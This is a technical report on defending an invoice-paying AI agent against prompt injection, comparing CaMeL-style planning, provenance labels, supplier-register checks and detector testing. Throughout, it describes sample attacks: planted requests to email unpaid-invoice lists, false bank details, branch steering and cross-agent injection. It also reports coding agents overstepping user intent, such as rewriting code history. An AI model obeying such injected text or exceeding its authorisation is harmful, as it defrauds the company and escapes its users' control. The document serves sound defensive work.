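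Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is also sceptical of detectors. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

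Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The accounts-payable agent has all three if it can read supplier contracts, open incoming email and send messages. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For example, if the agent can email only company addresses, a planted request for the list of unpaid invoices can't get it to an outsider by email. Web requests and links that a user might click can also carry data out, so the company has to close those routes too. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the published attacks of this kind, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

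The trifecta doesn't cover a misdirected payment, which can do harm without revealing any private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
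- C: it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, either through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The accounts-payable agent needs all three because it reads outsiders' invoices, uses the company's payment system and moves money. Splitting the work into two sessions would not be enough by itself, because if one session copies invoice details into a form and another pays from that form, a false account number still reaches the session that pays.

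Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with only A and C can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not just private ones, so an agent without B can act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. In its diagram, Meta also relabeled pairs of properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

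This reply answers the objection mainly by definition, and it relies on developers to judge correctly which systems are sensitive. A company might not think of its public website as sensitive, but an agent that reads outside web pages and posts to that site could publish a false notice of new bank details to customers.

An agent with only A and B can also cause harm. Suppose it reads supplier offers and past contracts, then recommends an offer to a clerk. It changes nothing itself, but planted text can bias the recommendation. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's answer.

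### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two language models, one that plans without reading outside text and one that reads outside text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, both describe how it works. When a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to pay the week's invoices, the steps would be:

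1. The planning model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. It does not read any emails or invoices.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches the mailbox, extracts the details of each invoice, looks up the supplier and schedules a payment.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their outputs in variables that the planning model never sees.
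4. When the program needs to make sense of some text, such as to find an invoice's total, the interpreter passes the text to the second, quarantined model. That model returns a value in a fixed format, such as a number.
5. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
6. Before each tool call, a policy function written by the developers checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

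If an invoice contains an instruction to email the list of unpaid invoices to an outsider, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no email tool. At worst, it can return a wrong value, and it can't add an email step to a program the planning model has already written. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity, because only trusted inputs determine which tool calls are possible and under what conditions.

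According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure in its original AgentDojo tests than methods that mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request or filter the available tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment even without policies. So did ELBA, a newer system that lets the model reading untrusted data call tools but restricts those calls afterwards.

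Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values that move through the program. If the program takes the account number from a fraudulent invoice, it will pay the fraudster without deviating from the plan. False data can also determine which of the plan's branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In one of the paper's attacks, the agent clicked an advert disguised as a cookie notice because the plan included a step for dismissing such notices. Similarly, if the accounts-payable plan pays overdue invoices immediately, a false claim that an invoice is overdue will bring the payment forward.

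### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which limits how data may move through a system. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes between confidentiality, which keeps sensitive data from unauthorised recipients, and integrity, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. A confidentiality rule could stop the agent from emailing the list of unpaid invoices to anyone outside the company. An integrity rule could stop it from paying into an account whose number came from an email.

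Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of an integrity rule for payments, written in temporal logic:

AG(send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted)).

AG means the condition holds at every point on every path through the program, and a tainted value is one derived from untrusted data. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. CaMeLoT checks such rules before the program runs. If the program could break one, the planning model receives a description of the failing path and tries to repair the plan. This avoids making tool calls for a plan that would fail at its last step.

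This rule is too strict for accounts payable, because the amount normally comes from the supplier's invoice. The company could instead allow an outside amount if it matches a purchase order. It could also require the steps to happen in a certain order. Nikolaou and colleagues have a rule that forbids isolating a computer from the network until the agent has confirmed which computer it is, if the name came from the quarantined model. The same form works for payments:

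AG(account from invoice ⇒ A[¬pay U account confirmed]).

The part in square brackets means that no payment happens until someone has confirmed the account. CaMeLoT can check that the plan has the confirmation step in the right place, but it can't compare the account numbers because nobody has opened the invoice yet. CaMeL has to compare them while the program runs.

Labels can also block too much. FIDES, another such system, gives the planning model's context a single label that combines the labels of everything in it. *APPA* (2026) points out that once an agent reads untrusted data, such a label may stay untrusted permanently and block every later action that requires trusted input. An accounts-payable agent might read one invoice and then be unable to pay any. APPA is designed to let an agent recover from this state.

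The interpreter can also miss cases where untrusted data affects a value without being copied into it, which Garby, Gordon and Sands examine in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). Suppose a program sets "dispute" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email disputes the invoice. If no email does, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it depends on what the emails contained. A rule that relies on that label could let outside text influence a payment.

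### Checking payments against the supplier register

The notice of changed bank details is easier to handle with the direct comparison described earlier. Software checks the account in each payment against the supplier register and, if they differ, holds the payment until someone has confirmed the change with the supplier. The check works the same way whether the new account number arrived in an explicit instruction, a polite notice or an ordinary invoice field.

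The agent could also use only the account number in the register and ignore the one on the invoice. A false number on the invoice would then have no effect, but the agent would miss a legitimate change. Comparing the two numbers catches both cases.

The register check doesn't show whether the company ordered the goods, whether the amount is right or whether the company has already paid the invoice. Each of those needs a separate check, such as against a purchase order or the payment history. The register check also works only if the agent that reads supplier emails can't edit the register.

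### Limiting what each tool can do

Restricting edits to the register is an example of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. The accounts-payable agent's login might work for the whole finance system, but the company can give it a tool that reads supplier records and none that changes them.

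David C cites a stricter principle from Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes content from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier can submit an invoice but can't schedule the company's payments, so an agent that has read the supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to schedule them either. The agent could draft a payment, and a separate program with access to the register could check the draft and make the payment.

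Approving a tool in advance doesn't guarantee that every use of it is safe. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mail tool that always runs the same code, but whose written description could tell the agent either to use a fixed template or to copy a password into the message. Someone who reviewed only the code couldn't tell the two versions apart.

PACE checks each call just before it runs. It turns the user's request into a permission with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration, and text written by the model can't widen that permission. It also traces possible routes from untrusted or private data to the action. In tests on 1,167 cases, with and without each component, checking effects against the user's permission accounted for most of the security gain.

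### Which missed attacks these limits stop

The table applies each limit to the kinds of injection that generic detectors tend to miss.

| Attack | Limits that stop the harm | Limits that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Field-specific wording: a notice worded like company procedure asks for the list of unpaid invoices | A plan with no email step; a rule on who may read the list; email restricted to company addresses | The register check, which covers only payments |
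| No instruction: an invoice gives a false account number | The register check; a rule against account numbers from untrusted sources | A fixed plan without such a rule; permission to pay any account |
| Several steps: one email changes the supplier's record and a later invoice matches it | Read-only access to the register; labels that stay with stored values | The register check, once the record is false |
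| A biased written recommendation | None of them reliably | All of them |

A fixed plan also handles instructions split across several emails, because the planning model never receives them. It is weaker against an attack that persists between runs. If the agent saves a false payment term as a note and the planning model later receives that note as trusted background, the model is exposed to an outsider's text, which the design was meant to prevent.

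A similar problem occurs when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to each of three agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A planted database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added the email step. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

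Biased recommendations get past all these limits because the harmful result is the answer itself. Suppose a clerk asks which of two suppliers to choose, and planted text in one offer plays down that supplier's late deliveries. CaMeL's quarantined model reads the offer, and its summary reaches the clerk as planned. There is no wrong account number to compare and no forbidden tool call to block. The wrong answers in Pai's first study of camouflaged injections are of this kind. Labels could show the clerk which documents an answer drew on, but not whether those documents were trustworthy. The company still depends on detectors and the clerk's checking for such answers.

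### Lost tasks

The table gives results for CaMeL and related systems from 2026. The benchmarks differ, so it doesn't rank the systems.

| System | Result under attack | Effect on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each of several agents | Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed on average; 13.4 fewer with the two strongest models |
| Multi-CaMeL | Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer on average; about 14 fewer with the two strongest models |
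| CaMeL for agents that operate a computer screen | The fixed plan rules out injected actions, but branch steering remains possible | Kept up to 57% of leading models' performance |
| APPA | No successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs | 64.2% to 91% completed |
| PACE | Lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14 | At most 3 points lost |

The attack figures for the first two systems come from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The task figures come from AssetOpsBench, an industrial maintenance benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran both systems without policies, so the results measure what a fixed plan achieves without rules about data. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL.

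Results varied widely between models around the 12.9% average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5.5, so CaMeL added no measurable security to GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to the model might still succeed, and a larger test by other researchers found successful attacks against every leading model it covered. The reason to use CaMeL on a strong model is control-flow integrity, which doesn't depend on how well the model resists injected instructions.

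Most tasks that fail under CaMeL fail because the planning model has to commit to a program before it knows what the tools will return. An ordinary agent that finds a reference to a separate contract in an invoice can open the contract, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. A request such as "do what the email asks" is harder still, because the email determines the actions and the model that reads untrusted data would have to list them.

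Planning ahead is especially hard for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half the branches were fallbacks that never ran. When the tests allow several attempts, they count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so those results are an upper bound on what a user would get from one run. Policies are also harder to write for such agents, because the same click can do different things on different screens. A company could avoid this by giving its agent a payment tool with a separate field for the account number, which software can check, instead of having it click through a bank's website.

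PACE lost far fewer tasks, but its guarantee is weaker. The configuration Li and colleagues tested can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, so their formal proof doesn't fully cover it. In a small test with an adaptive attacker, none of 30 attempts to exceed the user's permission succeeded, but the true success rate could still be around 10%.

### Engineering work and approvals

CaMeL needs more preparation than a detector. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format, because the planning model writes code for data it hasn't seen. They regard this as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. The company also has to write policies, decide which sources to trust and keep the register accurate. CaMeLoT makes some of the policy work easier by translating written requirements into logic, but someone still has to check that the logic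 matches what the company intended.

A person can approve actions that no rule can settle, but every request takes time and attention. *APPA* warns that mandatory approvals make agents less useful and cause approval fatigue. Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, though it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

The register check can keep the number of approval requests low. Suppose the company pays 400 invoices a week and four list an account that differs from the register. Asking the clerk to approve only the mismatched payments produces four requests a week, instead of the 400 needed to approve every payment.

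The approval screen should also show the clerk the account number on the invoice next to the one in the register. A request to approve "£4,200 to Northgate Ltd" looks correct even if the money is going to a fraudster, because the supplier and amount are both right. The payment software should fill in both account numbers directly, because if the agent wrote the summary, the same injection that changed the payment could also change what the clerk reads.

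## Fitting and testing a detector for one deployed agent

A company that checks payments against its supplier register still needs a detector for attacks that limits on actions don't stop, such as text that biases a recommendation. It can't choose one from published scores, because detector rankings change with the benchmark. It has to test candidates on its own agent's data, in five steps:

1. List every source that outsiders can write to.
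2. Collect the agent's own harmless tool outputs.
3. Build attacks of each kind that generic detectors miss, each with a harmless counterpart.
4. Set the threshold on one part of the data and test it on another.
5. Count the tasks the agent finishes as well as the attacks the detector catches.

### Sources and harmless outputs

The list of sources should include individual fields. In accounts payable, outsiders write email subjects, sender names, attachment file names, invoice line items and payment references. Their text can also reach the agent indirectly, such as through a note it saved after reading an email. Software can start the list. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes an automated tester that first scans the agent's environment and tool descriptions for external sources. Such a scan would find the mailbox, but it might not reveal that suppliers can edit their own contact names through a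 web portal, so someone who knows the business has to complete the list.

The harmless outputs should be exactly what the agent receives, after any conversion to JSON or YAML. Liu could replay benchmark tasks in an environment known to contain no attacks, but a company can't be sure that its real mail contains none. It can start with invoices that it has paid and reconciled with suppliers' statements, then have someone read the ones the detector scores highest. A few attacks left in this sample would make the threshold too high. For example, if the company sets the threshold so that ten of 1,000 supposedly harmless outputs score above it, and five of those are actually attacks, the detector will miss more attacks than it needs to.

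Liu suggests shortlisting detectors trained on inputs like the ones they will screen. In Liu's study, Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both sizes of PromptGuard 2 rarely raised false alarms on AgentDojo or τ-bench, yet each found most of the injections in both. A few minutes of testing can rule out the worst candidates. Liu excluded two other downloadable detectors because they flagged every passage of harmless software documentation. One of them also flagged the sentence "The weather is nice today."

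### Changing the format of the input

Before setting a threshold, the company can try presenting the same text to the detector in different ways. Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and gave PIGuard only the values. At the default threshold, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed (73.1% and 74.3%). Removing HTML tables, badges and links from software documentation cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on that text from 24.6% to 5.6%.

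These gains mostly disappeared at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, removing field names raised the share of AgentDojo's injections that PIGuard caught only from 2.1% to 3.0%. More than 1% of the harmless outputs must still have scored above nearly all of the attacks. ProtectAI v2 improved more, from 0.5% to 13.2%, but is still too weak to rely on.

A change that reduces false alarms can make detection worse at a strict threshold. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of its input. Labelling AgentDojo's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut the false-positive rate at the default threshold from 28.6% to 10.6%. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the same change lowered detection from 30.3% to 20.1%. On τ-bench, it raised detection from 92.3% to 95.2%.

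Reformatting is easy enough to try, provided the company sets a new threshold afterwards and uses the same format in operation. The detector also still has to read everything the agent reads. If the company strips an HTML comment from the detector's copy of an email but leaves it in the agent's copy, an attacker can hide an instruction in the comment.

### Test cases for each gap

Each attack in the test set needs a harmless counterpart that resembles it. Otherwise, a detector could score well by flagging every mention of a bank account. Pai's test of added examples did not rule this out.

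| Gap | Attack | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar format | An overt order in the remarks field of an electronic invoice | The same invoice with a delivery remark |
| Professional wording | A notice worded like company procedure that asks for the list of unpaid invoices | An auditor's request for the list, which the clerk has told the agent to answer |
| No instruction | An invoice with a false account number | An invoice with a new account number that the supplier has confirmed |
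| Several steps | Two emails that together redirect a payment | Two emails about a genuine change of account |
| Unrelated request | Invoice text that gives the agent an extra, harmless job | A covering note that asks for a receipt |

The pair with account numbers tests the whole system, not just the detector, and should confirm that another check catches the false one.

If a language model wrote all the attacks and people wrote all the harmless documents, a detector may learn to recognise the model's style instead of the attacks. To reduce this risk, staff could write some of both, or make attacks by changing a few words in real invoices.

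The company should report a separate detection rate for each gap, which requires enough test cases in each. If a detector catches 16 of 20 attacks, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%. These intervals are too narrow if many of the cases are small variations on one attack, because such cases add less information than independent ones.

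### Setting the threshold

The company could set the threshold on invoices from January to March, then test it on April's. Some suppliers should appear only in the test data, so the test includes invoice layouts the company didn't use to set the threshold.

Suppose the company sets the threshold using 1,000 harmless outputs and lets ten score above it. The actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 outputs and 100 above the threshold, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Both ranges assume the outputs are independent, but 200 invoices from one supplier's template are closer to one independent example than to 200.

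The target should come from the number of interruptions the clerks can accept. If a run reads 20 harmless outputs and the company will tolerate a false alarm in 1% of runs, the rate per output has to be about

1 − 0.99^(1/20) = 0.05%.

To be 95% confident that a detector meets this target, the company would need to test it on about 6,000 independent harmless outputs and get no flags. A company with less data could accept a higher false-positive rate and send flagged outputs to a second check.

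### Counting finished tasks

A detector that drops flagged outputs can also remove information the agent needs, so its effect on attacks isn't enough to judge its value. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attack in these results imitates the formatting that separates one speaker's turn from another. The PIPETTE agent has no detector, because the researchers retrained the model to resist injections.

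| Defence | Attack success | Tasks finished under attack | Tasks finished, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 0.2% | 16.2% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 1.4% | 31.0% | 63.9% |
| PIPETTE | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but under attack the agent finished only half as many tasks as it did with no defence. This drop does not appear in the figures measured without an attack. A fraudster who can add text to an email thread could use such a detector to block the genuine invoices in it.

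The last column also conflicts with Liu's results. Liu counted 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks as blocked by PIGuard, which would leave at most 40.2% that an agent could finish. But the agent in the study by He et al. finished 63.9% with PIGuard in place. The two studies may have used different settings, but another likely reason is that an agent can sometimes finish a task without the flagged output. For example, if a detector drops the message confirming a new password, the password has still changed.

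The number of flagged tasks is therefore only a rough estimate of how many will fail, so the company should run the agent with the detector on and check the results. A count of finished tasks can also miss harm. For example, if the accounts-payable agent doesn't receive confirmation of a payment, it might send the payment again.

### Variety in the attack data

If no released detector does well enough, the company can train one on its own examples. Automated tools can generate thousands of attacks, but *PIPETTE* provides evidence that a larger collection isn't always better. The study concerns adversarial training, in which developers retrain an agent on attacks that have worked against it.

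He et al. ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the combinations and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each set of attacks, then tested each retrained model on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. They reported the highest of the three attack success rates.

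Reinforcement learning here rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. Attacks succeeded in 47.5% of cases after the agent trained this way on PISmith's set and 27.5% after it trained on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith's set was larger. The table also covers a second model, a second training method (imitating correct actions) and the researchers' own attack generator, PIPETTE-Red.

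| Attack generator | Attacks, Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

He and colleagues suspect that the two published generators find a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, and then reuse it with new wording. To test this, they measured variety by technique:

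1. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. Software turns each description into an embedding.
3. An algorithm finds 32 recurring components that can be combined to approximate all the descriptions.
4. For a new attack, the software picks the components that best match its description. Another language model then grades how fully they explain the attack, on a scale that the researchers convert to 0 to 1.

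In the third step, the algorithm minimises

½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁,

where *X* holds the embeddings, *D* holds the components and Γ holds the weights that combine them. The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second keeps most weights at zero, so that each description uses only a few components.

A score near 1 means the collection already covers the new attack's technique. PIPETTE-Red adds 1 − score to the reward for a successful attack, which favours unfamiliar techniques over rewordings of familiar ones. For Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red's collection reached a score of about 0.60 on attacks from outside the study, while RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first two of nine measurements.

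This fits the explanation, but the evidence is limited. The largest gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer is 19 successful attacks against 11, out of 40. If the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. In the other three comparisons, the gap is only one or two cases, and one of them favours PISmith. The researchers also chose cases where simple attacks had already worked on an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

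PIPETTE-Red's advantage is larger and appears in all four settings, but its sets also contain the most attacks. It drew on twelve task combinations at each training step, compared with four for the other two generators, so task variety could explain some of the improvement. The researchers haven't checked the grading model against human judgement, and they don't claim that narrow technique coverage is the only cause of the gap.

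The study trained no detectors, so its implications for them are less certain. Rewording may help a classifier more than it helps an agent, because classifiers depend heavily on wording. But narrow training data can also limit a classifier. In WAInjectBench, a classifier trained on one web attack caught no examples of any of the others.

A company can test whether its detector catches unfamiliar techniques by sorting its attacks by technique, leaving one technique out of training and measuring detection on it. If adding more attacks doesn't improve that result, the collection probably needs new techniques, formats or professional vocabulary. For companies buying a detector, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends asking vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered, since a count of successful attacks may include thousands of copies.

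Even a varied test set is fixed, while a real attacker can keep trying. *AutoPI* (2026) summarises work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which most of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections let through more than 90% of attacks once attackers adapted to them. A detection rate measured on fixed attacks is therefore the most the company can expect against an adaptive attacker. The company should also give a tester a few hundred attempts against the complete system and record how many the tester needs to succeed.

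### How much a second layer adds

Adding another defence helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If the first layer misses a share *m*₁ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

*m*₁ × *P*(second misses | first misses).

Suppose each of two layers misses 20% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 4% of attacks (20% × 20%) get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 20% get past both, and the second layer adds nothing.

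Text detectors often miss the same attacks because they look for the same signs. In WAInjectBench, all the text detectors combined caught only 4% of the attack passages that contained no instruction. Detectors' errors can be more independent if they read different input. Azarafrooz's judge missed 12 of 26 adapted attacks when it read each session alone and 13 when it read the sessions joined together. It missed only 7 attacks both ways, close to the 6 expected if the errors were independent.

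To measure the overlap, the company has to run both layers on every test attack, including those the first layer would have blocked. The numbers in this example are invented.

| 200 attacks | Second layer catches | Second layer misses |
|---|---|---|
| First layer catches | 146 | 14 |
| First layer misses | 14 | 26 |

Each layer misses 40 of the 200 attacks, and 26 get past both. If the layers' errors were independent, only 8 would. Of the attacks that get past the first layer, 65% also get past the second. The company should then look at the 26. If most are invoices with false account numbers, a third text classifier probably won't help, but checking the numbers against a register will.

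Adding a second layer can also raise the false-positive rate. If either layer can block an output and each has a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless outputs rises from 18% with one layer to 33% with two.

Requiring both layers to agree before blocking an action reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this effect for a two-stage classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action. The first stage is fast and biased towards blocking. The second uses reasoning to check the actions that the first one flags, and the classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

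| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from employees' work) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 from real sessions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it allowed about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged in real sessions. With only 52 of those actions, the final miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In these sessions, the agent overstepped what the user wanted with no attacker involved, so the results don't measure how well the classifier stops injections.

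### A layered design for accounts payable

The following design combines a detector fitted by this procedure with the limits on actions described earlier.

| Layer | What it checks | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Every email, attachment and record the agent opens | The system holds that document and the agent continues with other invoices |
| Judge of proposed actions | Messages and payments, against the clerk's request and the company's rules | The agent receives the reason and can try another action |
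| Payment checks | Accounts, amounts and duplicates, against the company's records | The system holds the payment until someone confirms the details |
| Log review | Completed runs, saved notes and supplier disputes | Someone investigates and corrects any harm |

The judge should receive the request, the rules and the relevant register entry, but not the emails, so that instructions in an email can't reach it directly. Without the emails, the judge may not be able to tell whether a detail came from the right document. Software can label the detail with its source, such as "amount taken from invoice".

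An attack rarely has to get past every layer. A planted request for the list of unpaid invoices could trigger the classifier or the judge, and restrictions on outgoing email might also stop it. But only the payment checks are likely to catch a false account number, so if someone can alter the register, that attack may go undetected until the log review. The company should therefore protect the register before paying for another classifier.

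The clerks' workload also limits the design. Suppose the company pays 400 invoices a week and the agent reads five outputs for each, or 2,000 in total. A classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would hold about two harmless outputs a week. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of payments and the agent can't resolve any of them, that adds four cases. Four account mismatches would bring the clerks' total to about ten cases a week. If the classifier's false-positive rate were 1% instead, the total would be about 28.

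People are unreliable reviewers when they have to approve everything. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) describes a study, cited by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of deliberately inserted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. This report is second-hand, and the study tested coding commands, which are harder to check than whether two account numbers match. It still supports sending clerks a few specific questions instead of every payment.

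The log should contain each output exactly as the agent received it, every layer's score, the detector version and threshold, the proposed action, and the clerk's decision. It must include scores for unflagged outputs, since the company can't find misses or measure overlap without them. These records contain bank details and private messages, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

Searching for missed attacks at random would be slow. If one output in 1,000 contains an injection and the classifier misses 20% of them, about one unflagged output in 5,000 contains an attack, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain none. Reviewers can find more by starting with outputs just below the threshold, actions that another layer blocked, and payments that suppliers later dispute. They should still check some random outputs, because camouflaged attacks can receive very low scores.

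If a person could have spotted a missed attack from the detector's input alone, the company should add the attack and a harmless counterpart to the training data. If not, the company has to give the detector the missing information or add a check elsewhere. The company should also keep some attacks, and some whole techniques, out of training permanently so that later tests can measure how well the detector catches attacks it wasn't trained on.

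Retraining a detector changes its scores, so the company has to set a new threshold afterward. It should also repeat the tests when it changes the agent's model, adds a tool or starts receiving invoices in a new format.

### What model developers report

Anthropic's coding agent uses a similar combination. A probe scans each tool output, and if the output looks like an injection, the system adds a warning instead of dropping it. The agent keeps the information it needs, but a warning is weaker than removal because the agent may still follow the injection. The action classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool outputs, which could carry an injection, or the agent's reasoning, which could lead it to allow a bad action.

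When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try a safer one, so after a false alarm it usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. The accounts-payable agent could work the same way, except that it shouldn't look for another way to make a payment that the register check has stopped.

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and uses examples from it to decide what the classifier should block. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. A payment judge could make the same mistake if it treats "pay the week's invoices" as approval to pay into a new bank account.

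For browser agents, developers also train the model to resist injections. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this training, classifiers that scan incoming content, and testing by human experts. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge in a post about hardening its Atlas browser agent, and He and colleagues cite the post as an example of combining automated attacks with retraining.

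Some published figures give a rough idea of what safeguards add to a trained model. The last column is the reduction in attack success.

| Model and setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser, older safeguards | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5% |
| Opus 4.5, browser, improved safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% | 83% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
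| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 27% |

The browser figures come from Anthropic's post on prompt injection defences, the coding figures from VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 system card, and the last row from VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 card. The older browser safeguards stopped very few of the attacks that worked on the model. They may have been weak in general, or may have caught mostly attacks the model already resisted. A table of overlapping misses would distinguish the two. The attackers also adapted to the defences they faced, so the attacks with and without safeguards may have differed.

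Attack success rates depend heavily on the model and the setting. In the same report on Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reported success rates for browser attacks on models using extended thinking without safeguards: 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 29.7% for Mythos 5, 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Switching an agent's model could therefore change a company's exposure by a factor of ten or more, even if the detector stays the same.

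According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, presumably with safeguards on. If the scenarios were independent, a true success rate of about 2% per scenario could produce that result. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

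Most of these figures come from the developer's tests of its own products, and attack success rates don't account for false alarms. Anthropic publishes a false-positive rate for its action classifier, but its post on auto mode gives no error rates for the probe that scans tool outputs. A company using either kind of agent for payments would still have to measure false alarms on its own invoices and test whether a false account number gets through.
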